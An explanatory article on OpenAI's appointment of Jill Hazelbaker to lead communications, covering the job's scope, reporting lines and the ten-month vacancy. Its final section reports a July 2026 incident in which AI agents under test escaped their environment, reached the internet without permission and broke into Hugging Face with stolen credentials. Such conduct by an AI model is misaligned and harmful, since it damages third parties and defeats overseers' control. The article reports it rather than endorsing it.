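# OpenAI's appointment of Jill Hazelbaker to lead communications

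## OpenAI and the job of a communications chief

On 3 November 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced that Uber's president, Jill Hazelbaker, would become OpenAI's chief corporate affairs officer and lead its communications worldwide. OpenAI had been without a chief communications officer since January, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI hires Uber President Jill Hazelbaker to lead communications* (2026).

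### The company and its executives

OpenAI is an AI developer based in San Francisco. It researches the most capable AI models and turns them into products. According to OpenAI's *Leadership updates* (2025), the purpose of both is artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can do) that benefits all of humanity. The business, OpenAI Group PBC, is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. There is also a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and a committee of its board oversees safety and security practices at both organizations.

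In August 2026 OpenAI (2026) reported more than one billion weekly users and more than two million businesses, twice as many as a year before. The Information, a technology news site, estimated in July that OpenAI had roughly 4,500 employees. That is more than 220,000 weekly users per employee. Hardly any of those users will ever deal with anyone who works there, so their opinion of the company comes from the product, the news and what its executives say in public.

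Seven people come up repeatedly in the events that follow:

- Sam Altman is the chief executive.
- Greg Brockman, a co-founder, is the president and reports to Altman. He took over the product organisation in April 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026).
- Chris Lehane leads global affairs, which is OpenAI's work with governments and on public policy. He also ran the communications team while it had no chief.
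- Sarah Friar has been chief financial officer since June 2024, when OpenAI (2024) announced her appointment.
- Hannah Wong came from Apple in 2021 and was the company's first chief communications officer, from August 2024 to January 2026.
- Kate Rouch was chief marketing officer until she stepped back in the April reshuffle, which Business Chief's *Why is OpenAI Reshuffling its C-suite?* describes.
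- Jill Hazelbaker joined Uber in 2015, after Google and Snap, and became its president in May 2026, as Constantin (2026) recounts in *‘Most profound shift of our lifetime’*.

### What a communications chief does

A chief communications officer (CCO) is the executive in charge of what a company says to the press, the public and its own staff. When OpenAI created the title for Wong, it put her in charge of media relations, internal communications, strategic messaging, events, brand design, social media, and community and talent partnerships, according to Axios' *OpenAI names Hannah Wong as chief communications officer* (2024). Media relations means answering reporters' questions and deciding which reporters to approach with which news. Internal communications are the memos and meetings through which employees learn what their company is doing, ideally before they read about it elsewhere. Strategic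 messaging is a looser term for choosing the few claims a company most wants people to believe about it and making sure its executives don't contradict them.

Wong's list doesn't mention crisis response, at least under that name, although it is the part of the job that outsiders notice most. The OpenAI Foundation, the company's nonprofit sibling, includes it in its *Head of Communications* posting as "issues management", the trade's term for dealing with trouble before and after it reaches the press. The person hired would draw up procedures so that the organisation can act quickly, answer urgent press inquiries, coach other executives as spokespeople and, for the larger initiatives, speak for the organisation in person. The Foundation's post is separate from Hazelbaker's, but these duties are standard for communications chiefs.

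Statements by executives are the most visible part of a communications chief's work and the hardest to control. Staff can draft a speech, rehearse an interview or talk someone out of a post, but they cannot make a chief executive follow the script. This matters more at OpenAI than at most companies because people often treat its executives as spokespeople for the whole AI industry, as Lindsey Held, then its head of public relations, told Axios in 2024. The Information reported that some candidates for Wong's old job had raised this difficulty with the company. They said that Altman and his colleagues speak publicly with few restrictions, and that Altman in particular makes many appearances and seems to set his own agenda.

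Much of the daily work is closer to editing. Wong told Axios that her team had to use "broad, simple language" for every audience, and the team ran its drafts through ChatGPT with prompts such as "poke holes in this argument". The team grew from eight members when ChatGPT launched to more than 50 across the United States, Europe and Asia by August 2024, and its roles became more specialised. Reporting on an earlier round of hiring, Axios listed Liz Bourgeois as lead for policy communications and Steve Sharpe for partnerships, with Lindsay McCallum supporting product and research. The head of a team like that probably writes few statements personally and spends more time deciding who speaks and settling disagreements, such as when the product specialist wants to announce something that the policy specialist would rather hold back for a month.

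Corporate affairs usually covers reputation, brand and outside relationships as well as communications. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that Hazelbaker's post is new and goes beyond that of a typical communications chief. According to Constantin, it covers communications, reputation, the corporate brand, social media, partnerships and work to build public trust. The change is smaller than the new title suggests, because Wong already handled social media, brand design and some of the partnerships. The main additions are reputation and trust, which are outcomes that depend heavily on other executives' decisions about products, safety and money.

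The title of chief corporate affairs officer also covers different duties at different companies. Hazelbaker held the same title at Uber, where she oversaw marketing, public policy, safety and the company's people teams as well as communications, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Says Uber's Jill Hazelbaker Will Lead Corporate Affairs* (2026). The responsibilities OpenAI described to Bloomberg include neither marketing nor public policy.

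### Marketing, global affairs and financial communications

Marketing exists to win and keep customers. Marketers control their wording because they buy or own most of the space they use, while a press officer has to work through a reporter, who will also call a critic. Marketing normally starts by making people aware that a product exists. OpenAI could nearly skip this step, as MacLellan (2024) observed in *OpenAI’s marketing head shares the one big mistake CMOs are making*, because excitement about ChatGPT had already made people aware of it before Krithika Muthukumar arrived as vice president of marketing in 2023. By 2026 the company was trying to win large corporate customers, and Haranas (2026), in *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026*, listed the global marketing chief of the software company ServiceNow among OpenAI's recruits. Rouch's post was still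 vacant in late September, according to Umoh, in *OpenAI is facing a communications challenge—without a communications chief*.

OpenAI's global affairs team handles what many companies call government relations, dealing mainly with lawmakers, regulators and officials. In September 2026, as states were trying to regulate AI, Lehane's team hired three people with ties to both parties to work on state policy. Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026) reports that one of them, Jessica Schumer, a former chief of staff at President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, was to oversee policy and partnerships in the Northeast.

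In practice, OpenAI's Global Affairs and communications work overlap. In early November, the company's Global Affairs news page carried posts on AI infrastructure and the Grid Protectors Program, while the communications team had a policy lead. Either side could reasonably issue a press statement about a proposed law.

Financial communications are what a company tells investors and the financial press. They are a separate specialty because securities rules limit what a company may say around a share sale to stir up interest in its shares outside the official offering documents. Even an optimistic interview about next year's revenue can create a legal problem. OpenAI is preparing for a possible initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the general public, and keeps this work separate from the rest of communications. Josh King, hired in July 2026 as a vice president of communications,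 oversees all financial communications and reports to Friar. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s search for a chief communications officer hits 9 months* that an outside firm, Brunswick Group, supports him.

Suppose, for example, that on a Friday night an intruder breaks into an AI company's systems and copies the names and email addresses of its business customers. The security team fixes the vulnerability and starts working out what was taken. By Saturday morning, a reporter has heard about the breach.

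The communications team now has to say something before anyone knows the full story. It would probably put out a short statement that confirms the break-in, gives the facts the security team is sure of and promises an update by a stated hour. It would also write to employees, prepare the chief executive for questions and decide who talks to the press. Marketing would pull the advertisement that promises corporate buyers airtight security, postpone Monday's product launch and help with the email to affected customers. Global affairs would call the agencies and legislators who follow the company, so that they don't first hear about the break-in in the news, and would handle their letters afterwards. Whoever runs financial communications would work with the lawyers to decide what investors need to hear and when, and would check that the press statement is consistent with what investors are told.

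All four groups get their facts from the same security engineers, and those facts keep changing over the weekend. If a press officer says on Saturday that the intruder took no customer data, and a lobbyist tells a senator's office on Monday that 10,000 customers are affected, the contradiction becomes a news story itself, often a worse one than the break-in. Somebody has to keep the accounts consistent. A mid-level manager can do this for a minor incident, but when the chief financial officer and the head of global affairs disagree, it takes someone of similar rank.

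### Why the reporting line matters

A communications chief's reporting line, meaning who their boss is, has a large effect on when they learn about decisions. People tend to hear early about decisions their own boss makes or is present for, and late about everyone else's.

Suppose a product team decides on Monday to have its product store more of users' conversations, and plans to announce the change on Thursday. A communications chief who is at Monday's meeting can ask what reporters will ask: whether users can refuse, how long the company keeps the data, and why it needs the data at all. If the answers are poor, the company can still change the feature or the date. A communications chief who hears on Wednesday evening can change only the wording of the announcement. If the announcement goes badly, the public may well blame poor communication in both cases, though in the second the communications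 chief had no say in what caused the reaction.

Umoh makes the same point about OpenAI, that an executive's place in the hierarchy determines their access and influence while leaders are making decisions. She quotes Bill Margaritis, who led communications at FedEx for 15 years and thinks the communications chief should sit with management as an "early warning system for the enterprise". Security chiefs have had a similar argument about their own position. One in five of them report directly to the chief executive. Andy Ellis thinks that is far too few, and Kell (2024) quotes him in *Why CISOs should report to the CEO—and not the CIO* on the value of "being in the room where it happens". Margaritis is arguing for the standing of a job he used to hold, and he gives an opinion rather than a measurement of how companies fare under each arrangement. But his point about timing holds regardless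 of his authority, because executives can't warn against a decision they haven't heard about.

OpenAI has tried or considered several reporting lines for its communications chief. Wong reported directly to Altman. When she resigned, the plan was for a vice president, Lindsey Held Bolton, to lead the team temporarily and report to Rouch, the marketing chief, according to Axios' *OpenAI comms chief Hannah Wong to depart the company* (2025). That would have put at least one more executive between the communications team and Altman. It would also have given the team a boss whose main job was selling the product, which is awkward when the company should say something unflattering about it. During the search for Wong's successor, the company considered having the new chief report to either the marketing chief or Brockman, and Hazelbaker reports to Brockman.

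How good that position is depends on how Brockman spends his time, and accounts from the summer of 2026 differ. In July, The Information described him as spending most of it writing code. A month later, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) described him as involved at every level of the company, building a new leadership team and meeting more customers and staff than ever before. Axios' account fits better with Brockman taking charge of products in April, and if it is accurate, Hazelbaker will be close to the decisions most likely to need explaining. She will still be one step further from Altman than Wong was, and Altman's public remarks were what worried the other candidates.

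## The appointment of November 2026

OpenAI announced the appointment on the day of the US midterm elections. According to EconoTimes, Hazelbaker would oversee global communications and "corporate positioning" as chief corporate affairs officer. Positioning means how a company wants people to see it, especially compared with its competitors. OpenAI told Forlini that she would report to Brockman and start in early December. She will stay on the East Coast and spend part of her time at headquarters in San Francisco.

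As of 5 December, there seem to be no news reports that she has started, but this is little evidence of a delay because her start date was given only as "early December". Forlini writes that OpenAI appears to have made her an offer she could not refuse, after she declined the job in the spring, but gives no figure for her pay. As a private company, OpenAI doesn't have to publish what it pays its executives. If it sells shares to the public, US rules would normally require it to disclose the pay of its chief executive, its chief financial officer and its three other highest-paid executives, so Hazelbaker's pay would become public only if she were one of those three.

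Neither Forlini nor EconoTimes names a successor at Uber. As a listed company, Uber must report the appointment of a new president to the US securities regulator, so the name of a successor with that title would soon be public. Uber could also leave the title vacant and divide Hazelbaker's duties among other executives.

Forlini wrongly writes that Hazelbaker served as Uber's president and chief corporate affairs officer "for the past 11 years". She joined Uber in 2015 but became president only in May 2026, as both Constantin and Le Monde Informatique's *OpenAI recrute Jill Hazelbaker, présidente d'Uber, pour renforcer sa stratégie de communication* report. An undated biography from Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD), which lists her on its board, gives her earlier titles as chief marketing officer and senior vice president of corporate affairs. According to Constantin, the promotion to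 president added human resources and real estate to her duties. When OpenAI announced her move, she had a decade of experience in communications and policy at Uber but had been president for only about six months.

### Wong's duties and Hazelbaker's

When OpenAI made Wong its first chief communications officer in August 2024, Axios published a list of what she would oversee. The closest equivalents for Hazelbaker are an OpenAI spokesperson's statement to Bloomberg, which Constantin relays, and a slightly more specific list in Le Monde Informatique. The table below compares them.

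| | Wong, August 2024 | Hazelbaker, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Chief communications officer | Chief corporate affairs officer |
| Reports to | Sam Altman | Greg Brockman |
| Media relations | Listed | Not listed separately, but part of global communications |
| Internal communications | Listed | Not listed separately, probably part of global communications |
| Strategic messaging | Listed | Not listed separately, probably part of corporate positioning |
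| Events | Listed | Not listed |
| Brand | Brand design | Corporate brand |
| Social media | Listed | Listed |
| Partnerships | Community and talent | Cultural and community |
| Reputation | Not listed | Listed |
| Building public trust | Not listed | Listed |

These are summaries for journalists, and one may leave out a duty Hazelbaker has because nobody thought to mention it. It would be odd if she led global communications but not the press office. It is less clear whether she runs events, since a marketing department could also do that.

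The partnerships look like much the same work under a new description. Hazelbaker will probably handle relationships that bring in goodwill more than revenue, and Wong already had most of those. Le Monde Informatique reports that OpenAI has recruited Brian Landsman from Salesforce to lead global partnerships, so he will probably handle the deals through which the company sells its products.

Brand is a clearer case of a duty that has grown. Brand design covers the look of a company, including its logo, typefaces and style of pictures. The corporate brand also includes what people associate with the company's name, and a design team has limited control over that. If people associate OpenAI with a helpful chatbot, that is mostly because of the product teams' work, and a better typeface wouldn't stop people from associating the company with security failures.

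Trust is a weaker example, even though it is new to the list. In March 2024, five months before Wong received her title, Lindsey Held told Axios that the communications team was educating the public about OpenAI's tools "while also continuing to build trust". She added that the team aimed to be transparent and forthright about safety work. So the team already had this aim under Wong. OpenAI has since made it an explicit responsibility of one executive, whom Brockman can at least question about it.

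The list also omits the largest change in the job, the size of the audience. Axios put ChatGPT's weekly users at 100 million when Wong became chief communications officer. Both lists include "social media", but a badly worded post about a change to ChatGPT now concerns roughly ten times as many people, many of whom use it for work or school.

### Was it a vacancy or a new job?

Forlini writes that Hazelbaker is replacing Wong in a key role that had been vacant for nearly a year. OpenAI's spokesperson called it a new and wider role. The descriptions are partly compatible, since a company can fill a vacancy and expand the job at the same time. But Forlini's suggests that in 2026 OpenAI lacked someone to do an existing job, while the spokesperson's suggests that the company decided it needed a different job.

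Most of the table supports Forlini. Hazelbaker takes over the team Wong used to run, and the table lists social media, brand and community partnerships under both women. In September, during the search, OpenAI told Fortune that it was in no rush to fill the role and wanted the right candidate, which suggests that the role already existed. Later that month, Umoh also described the search as one for a chief communications officer.

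While the title was vacant, Lindsey Held Bolton and then Lehane led the communications team, according to Le Monde Informatique. OpenAI had no executive of Wong's rank whose only job was communications.

The spokesperson is right that the post covers more than a typical communications chief's job. Many communications chiefs have no say over brand design, and many have little to do with community partnerships. But Wong's job was also broader than usual, and the new one is only a little broader than hers.

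OpenAI may also have described the job as new because Hazelbaker was a president at Uber, and "chief communications officer" would have looked like a demotion. This is a guess, and OpenAI may well have wanted a broader post anyway. The spokesperson's account would be better supported if staff or money had moved to Hazelbaker from other departments, or if she had been given a formal role in deciding when products launch. Neither Forlini nor EconoTimes reports any such change.

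Her job may be narrower than Wong's in one respect. If Josh King keeps financial communications, her "global communications" role will not cover what OpenAI tells investors, which will matter more as a share sale gets closer.

### From Altman to Brockman

Hazelbaker plainly has less than Wong had only in her reporting line, because she reports to Brockman rather than Altman. Axios wrote in 2024 that Wong would "continue to report" to Altman, so OpenAI's head of communications answered to the chief executive even before the company created the senior title. Reporting to Brockman is also a step down from Hazelbaker's last job, since a later version of the MADD biography says she reported directly to Uber's chief executive.

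Hazelbaker reports to Brockman, who would normally set her goals and budget and judge her work. Because he also runs the product organisation, the change puts communications and product under the same executive.

Suppose Hazelbaker wants to delay a launch by two weeks because the company can't yet explain how a new feature handles medical records. The product team wants to go ahead because a competitor is about to release something similar. Under the old arrangement, the head of communications could take the matter to Altman, who would hear from both sides. Now Hazelbaker would appeal first to Brockman, who is also responsible for getting the product out. He may agree with her, and he will know the details. But he has a larger stake in the launch than a chief executive with less direct responsibility for products would have.

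She could still go directly to Altman. OpenAI said that she would work alongside its leaders, and a former president of Uber can probably get a meeting without much trouble. The reporting line determines who decides by default, but much of an executive's influence comes from informal conversations. Living on the other side of the country may make those conversations rarer, depending on how much time she spends in San Francisco.

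### The division of work with Lehane

Hazelbaker's appointment again separates communications from global affairs. While Lehane ran both, OpenAI didn't need a precise boundary between them. If a reporter and a senator asked about the same bill, both questions went to him.

The main responsibilities of each job are fairly clear. Lehane leads the work with governments, including the state policy team that Axios reported on in September. Hazelbaker leads communications but not public policy. At Uber she ran both and could settle disagreements between the lobbyists and the press office herself, but at OpenAI she will have to settle them with Lehane.

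Two descriptions of the job could suggest that she is taking over some of his work, but neither is good evidence that OpenAI has moved any policy work to her. In *OpenAI taps former Uber executive Jill Hazelbaker to lead corporate affairs*, Hsiao (2026) writes that Hazelbaker will shape how OpenAI engages the public and "the institutions influencing AI's future". Those institutions could include parliaments and regulators, but the phrase is broad enough to cover universities, charities and the press. Le Monde Informatique translates corporate affairs as "affaires institutionnelles", which French companies often use for government relations, though its list of her duties contains no government work.

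The boundary is harder to draw on subjects that are both political and public, such as data centres. Forlini reports that opposition to them had become one of the main issues in the midterms. OpenAI's newsroom files its posts on AI infrastructure under Global Affairs. That label suggests the company thinks of the subject as policy, though it doesn't prove who wrote or approved the posts.

People who live near a proposed data centre may see it differently, because they want to know whether their electricity bills will rise and will judge OpenAI by the answer. The issue therefore affects the company's reputation, which is Hazelbaker's responsibility. Lehane's staff could sensibly negotiate with the state and the county while hers deal with the newspapers and the public. But if Lehane's staff promise a governor that households won't pay for new power lines, Hazelbaker's press officers will have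 to defend that promise for years, so they need a chance to question it first.

Several practical details are not public, at least in the November coverage:

- It isn't clear whether the people who handle policy communications will answer to Hazelbaker or to Lehane.
- OpenAI has not explained who will speak for it when a proposed law becomes national news.
- Nor is it clear whether Lehane will hand over the whole communications team when Hazelbaker starts, or who will decide when the two of them disagree.

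The last of these probably matters most, because two experienced executives can work out the rest themselves in a few weeks as long as each knows who has the final word.

### What Brockman and Hazelbaker said about trust

The public statements on 3 November were mostly about trust. Brockman said that "how we communicate, engage, and earn public trust has never been more important", and praised Hazelbaker's understanding of the responsibilities that come with building technology at a global scale. Hazelbaker called AI the "most profound technological shift of our lifetime". Constantin quotes a longer version of her statement, in which she added that the stakes were enormous and that building public trust had "never been more consequential".

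Brockman and Hazelbaker talked about trust, though OpenAI could have introduced her as someone who would help it explain new products or reach new countries. Appointment announcements are cautious, but by choosing that subject the two came close to admitting that the company has a problem with trust. The remarks that Forlini and Constantin quote don't mention any particular cause.

OpenAI also said that Hazelbaker would help to "deepen public understanding of AI and strengthen trust in its mission". Pairing these aims suggests that people will trust the company more once they understand the technology better. Held made a similar argument in 2024, telling Axios that AI is "less futuristic and scary if you understand the tangible value".

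This is plausible for people who are nervous about AI because they have never used it. A teacher who expects a chatbot to be useless or sinister may change her mind after it helps her plan a lesson. It is much less plausible for people who already understand what they object to. Forlini notes that critics have faulted OpenAI for saying too little about its operations, and that in July its AI agents hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, during training. Someone who has read a clear account of that incident may reasonably trust OpenAI less. To regain that person's trust, the company would have to show what it has changed.

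## The ten-month vacancy and the offer she refused

Hannah Wong's resignation became public in mid-December 2025, when Axios reported that she would leave at the end of January. Altman and Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's chief executive of applications, praised her in a joint statement for bringing "clarity to complex ideas". Wong wrote on LinkedIn that after nearly five years it was time to step back. TechRadar's *OpenAI's communication chief steps down* reported that she planned a break with her family before her next job, and took her wording to mean that leaving was her own decision.

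Her successor would have a lot to live up to. Wong had built the communications team almost from nothing, and eWeek's *OpenAI Communications Chief Exits* (2025) credits her with managing the public side of OpenAI's worst crisis, the five days in November 2023 when the company fired and rehired Altman and 93% of employees threatened to quit. When she resigned, she had been chief communications officer for about 16 months, since August 2024, not four months as eWeek writes.

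Reports disagree about when Wong left. The Information puts her departure in December, and Forlini dates the LinkedIn post to January. But eWeek quoted the post on 16 December, so she evidently announced her decision in December and left at the end of January, as Axios had said she would.

The length of the vacancy depends on whether it is counted from the announcement of Wong's departure or from the departure itself. When Forlini wrote on 23 September that nine months had passed, she was in effect counting from the announcement, because Wong had been gone for less than eight. Counted from Wong's departure at the end of January, the vacancy had lasted just over nine months when OpenAI announced Hazelbaker's appointment, and it would reach ten by the time Hazelbaker was due to start.

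### The interim heads and the search

OpenAI planned for Kate Rouch, the marketing chief, to supervise Lindsey Held Bolton as interim head and run the search for a permanent successor. Held Bolton was an obvious choice because she had led the company's public relations in 2024 and knew the reporters and staff.

The plan depended heavily on Rouch, who was running the search, and in April she stepped down to concentrate on recovering from cancer. Gary Briggs, a former marketing chief of Meta who had covered for her during an earlier leave, filled in again. Axios reported that Briggs would recruit the next permanent marketing chief, but its article doesn't mention who would take over the search for a communications chief. OpenAI also lost one of the people who had been speaking for it during the vacancy, because Simo went on medical leave at the same time. Kerry Flynn, a media reporter at Axios,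 pointed out that Simo had been a prominent voice in the company's announcements, both to the public and to staff.

At some point Lehane took charge of the communications team. Forlini writes that he had led it since Wong's departure, and Constantin gives the same date. Le Monde Informatique puts Held Bolton first, which fits better with what OpenAI planned in December, and "since January" may just be shorthand for a period with two interim heads. OpenAI may also have changed its plan before Wong left. April would have been a natural time for a handover, because Held Bolton's boss had just left, but nobody has published a date for one.

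OpenAI offered the job to Hazelbaker in the spring, and she turned it down. Forlini has this from a person familiar with the search, who also called her the company's top choice. The Information named two other people with whom OpenAI had discussed the post:

- Sarah O'Brien runs communications for Jony Ive, Apple's former design chief.
- Aaron Zamost is a former communications executive at the payments company Square.

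There are no reports that either of them received an offer. The Information wrote that OpenAI had spoken to several candidates but "hasn't pulled the trigger", which makes the company sound indecisive. According to Forlini's later account, OpenAI decided quite early whom it wanted, but that person turned down the job.

Over the summer, OpenAI's own recruiters struggled to fill the role, so the company hired Daversa Partners, an executive search firm it had used before. Search firms approach people who have good jobs and aren't looking for new ones, which describes most of the plausible candidates. Three sources told Forlini that few people were both qualified for such a high-pressure, public role and willing to take it. Daversa declined to comment, and it isn't known whether the firm helped bring Hazelbaker back. OpenAI already knew her, so it may not have needed an introduction.

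### Why she may have refused

Hazelbaker declined to comment on the refusal when Forlini asked her in September. The explanations come from anonymous sources, and the most detailed is from someone who had talked to OpenAI directly about the position and thought highly of her. This person gave three likely reasons: she had an excellent relationship with Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi; Uber paid her extremely well; and she lived in Washington, D.C. with her family and was "not going to move".

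These reasons are guesses by people who know her. Forlini writes that Hazelbaker "may have" refused because of them, and wrote in November that her sources "suspected" them. None of the sources claims that Hazelbaker told them why. The guesses could still be right, since colleagues often have a fair idea of why someone stays in a job. But they could learn about her home and salary much more easily than about any private doubts she might have had about OpenAI's safety record or working with Altman.

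The terms announced in November clearly address one of the three reasons, since she is staying on the East Coast. The source who said she wouldn't move was right. If OpenAI insisted on San Francisco in the spring and gave way by the autumn, that would explain why she changed her mind. However, the terms of the spring offer are not public. OpenAI may have been willing to let her stay in Washington all along, in which case she changed her mind for another reason.

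Pay is harder to judge, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed what it offered her either time. OpenAI could certainly have outbid Uber. Forlini called the job a rare chance to get a significant stake before the company goes public, and reported that OpenAI was exploring a private funding round that could value it at up to $1.5 trillion. At that valuation, even 0.01% of the company would be worth $150 million on paper. Nobody has reported how much stock Hazelbaker will receive, if any, and shares in a private company can be hard to sell. But if even a small stake could be worth that much, a high salary at Uber might not have been enough to keep her there.

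Nothing in a contract with OpenAI could replace her relationship with Khosrowshahi, and there is no sign that it had soured. They appeared together at an Uber party in Washington on 2 July, after she had turned OpenAI down. She may have decided that a good boss was no longer enough reason to stay.

Uber made Hazelbaker one of its two presidents in May, according to Axios' *Uber now has 2 presidents to lead platform expansion* (2026). The Next Web's *Uber cuts nearly a quarter of its HR division* gives the date as 11 May. Forlini dates the refusal only to "the spring", so it could have come before or after her promotion.

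If Hazelbaker knew in April that a promotion was coming, she had a good reason to refuse OpenAI's offer. Uber might have promoted her partly to keep her. A more ordinary explanation is that somebody had to take over the work of Uber's chief people officer, Nikki Krishnamurthy, whose departure preceded the promotion, according to The Next Web. Either way, Hazelbaker left a bigger job at Uber than she had held at the start of the spring. That makes her eventual acceptance more surprising and suggests that OpenAI improved its offer or that she came to see the work differently.

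She has not publicly explained what changed her mind. Her November statement was about the importance of AI and public trust, which presumably mattered just as much to her in April.

### Where the job should sit

OpenAI may have improved the offer by making the job more senior. In late September, it had not yet decided whether the new executive would report to Brockman or the marketing chief, according to Umoh, who cites Forlini's reporting.

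Bill Margaritis, the former FedEx executive who wants communications chiefs to sit with top management, assumes that a company's reputation depends mainly on what it decides to do. If he is right, the marketing option is worse, because the communications chief would have to rely on the marketing chief to pass on an unwelcome warning.

The case for marketing starts from a different problem, that separate departments can easily tell people different things. Khosrowshahi combined Uber's marketing, communications and policy teams in 2019 because he wanted riders, partners, journalists and policymakers to hear a "consistent, unified narrative" (Fortune, 2019). OpenAI has a similar problem. A nurse who uses ChatGPT at work may see an advertisement for it in the morning and read about a security failure in the evening, and she won't care that two departments wrote the messages. Marketing departments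 also tend to have larger budgets and better research on public opinion, which would both help a communications team.

Altman's remarks give this view some support. Umoh quotes him as admitting that the AI industry has done a "terrible job" of explaining the technology's benefits to ordinary people. He also said that if the public misunderstands OpenAI's approach to safety, the company has communicated badly. If misunderstanding is the main problem, clearer and more frequent explanation should help, and marketers are good at that. But if people understand the approach and dislike it, Margaritis has the better argument, because the communications chief needs enough influence to get it changed.

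Uber's example also gives only limited support to the marketing option. Khosrowshahi abolished the post of chief marketing officer, which Rebecca Messina had held for nine months, and gave the combined team to Hazelbaker, who already ran policy and communications. He therefore put marketing under a communications executive, while OpenAI was considering the reverse. His argument supports having one team with one head, but it doesn't show which profession the head should come from.

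Other technology companies have not settled on one arrangement. Everything-PR's *Big Tech Communications* (2026) compared 12 of them in November and found that three paired communications with marketing, while five grouped it with corporate or public affairs. Three had a standalone communications officer, and one combined the job with managing staff. The site could establish a reporting line for eight of the communications heads:

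| Reports to | Companies |
|---|---|
| Chief executive or co-chief executive | Apple, Cisco, Netflix, Intel, Adobe |
| President | OpenAI, Microsoft |
| Member of the chief executive's leadership team | Airbnb |

Everything-PR, a public relations trade site, chose the companies itself and warns that they don't represent the whole technology sector. The comparison doesn't measure how the companies' reputations fared, so it can't show which arrangement works best. Reporting to a president is unusual in this group but not unique to OpenAI. Microsoft made its change this autumn, after Frank X. Shaw, its communications chief for 17 years, announced that he would leave. The resemblance is limited because Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, is a lawyer known for his work on public policy, while Brockman runs products.

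OpenAI also had a practical reason to avoid the marketing option, since Rouch's old job had no permanent holder. Briggs was filling in, and Chowdhry (2026) reported in *OpenAI* in May that Colin Fleming was joining from ServiceNow as chief marketing officer for business. Fleming's title covers only part of the company's marketing, so Umoh could still describe the overall post as vacant in September. Anyone who accepted the communications job under that arrangement would have agreed to work for someone OpenAI might not choose for months.

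Hazelbaker probably would not have accepted a job reporting to a marketing chief, since she had run marketing at Uber and was now one of its presidents. A less experienced candidate might have been happy with that arrangement, so the reporting line also determined who would consider the job. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI first decided that the role would report to Brockman and then went back to Hazelbaker, or offered her that reporting line to recruit her. Either would be consistent with the company's statement that her role was new.

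OpenAI's explanation for the delay, that it wanted the right person and wasn't rushing, is believable but incomplete. A bad appointment at this level can take a year to undo, and the company eventually got the candidate it had wanted most. But the search would have ended within months if Hazelbaker had accepted in the spring, so her refusal explains the length of the vacancy at least as much as OpenAI's patience does. Waiting for the right person also doesn't explain why the company was still undecided about the reporting line nine months after Wong resigned. Several candidates probably wanted to know the reporting line, and OpenAI could have settled it before choosing anyone.

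### An empty post and a working team

Wong's post was vacant, but her department still had staff. The team Axios described in 2024 included specialists who could handle much of the work without her. One was Liz Bourgeois, who had managed strategic communications for the US Treasury and Meta and was, according to Axios, OpenAI's first communications hire based in Washington. Some of these people may have left by 2026, but there is no report that the team shrank or that the press office stopped answering inquiries.

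Paul Argenti, who has taught corporate communications at Dartmouth's Tuck School of Business for 45 years, told Forlini that OpenAI could "most certainly" operate without a chief communications officer. But he worried about what repeated controversies would do to the company's value when it sells shares. During the vacancy, reporters still got statements and employees still got memos, and in a quiet year few people outside the company might have noticed the gap.

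The interim arrangement was probably weakest on long-term decisions. A temporary head can approve a press release as well as a permanent head can, but has less reason to reorganise the team, replace a poor manager or start a long argument with the product department, because a successor may soon reverse the result. Held Bolton, as a vice president under Rouch, also had less standing than Wong.

Lehane was senior enough to argue with anyone at OpenAI, but he lacked time because he was also running global affairs in an election year. When a story involved both the public and a regulator, he had to decide what OpenAI should say to each, without a communications chief of equal rank to tell him if he was wrong.

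## Explaining the 2026 safety incidents without a communications chief

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack another company. Any communications department would have found this hard to explain, and OpenAI's had only an interim head.

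### From the first warning to the public statement

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) of 16 July attributed the break-in to an autonomous AI system but admitted that the company didn't know which model was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data.

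According to OpenAI's technical report, an alert on 19 July led its security staff to investigate the company's own research systems. On 20 July they found stolen Hugging Face credentials, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. OpenAI told Hugging Face about the connection that day and the public on 21 July.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
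| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to a cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI investigates an outage that the agents caused |
| 11–13 July | The agents compromise parts of Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer |
| 20 July | OpenAI links the break-in to its agents and tells Hugging Face |
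| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public on its website |
| 28 and 29 July | OpenAI adds to its statement and corrects it |
| 5 August | Two employees describe the origins of the incident at a conference |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside research groups publish full reports |

OpenAI discovered its part in the break-in on 20 July and published within about a day, but it had known for much longer that its agents were misbehaving. It admitted this on 26 August in two accounts with slightly different wording. In the technical report, it wrote that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, it wrote that they "should have". The second wording admits fault much more plainly, and a careful editor would have made the two match.

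It isn't public when Altman, Brockman or the communications team first heard about the agents' behaviour. This matters for judging the communications team, which may have had weeks to prepare or only a few hours.

### What OpenAI added and corrected

OpenAI (2026) titled its 21 July statement "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". Someone who read only the title could have concluded that OpenAI was helping the victim of somebody else's attack. OpenAI did admit in the opening paragraph that its models were responsible, and it called the incident unprecedented.

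No OpenAI executive signed the statement. It quoted only Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, who thanked OpenAI for its collaboration. It contained no apology, although Hugging Face had apologised to its own users five days earlier. OpenAI also used it to encourage security teams to apply for access to its models.

The Record, a cybersecurity news site, pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed what data the agents reached, how long they had access before anyone noticed, or which software was vulnerable. OpenAI named the software a week later. It also disclosed that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident.

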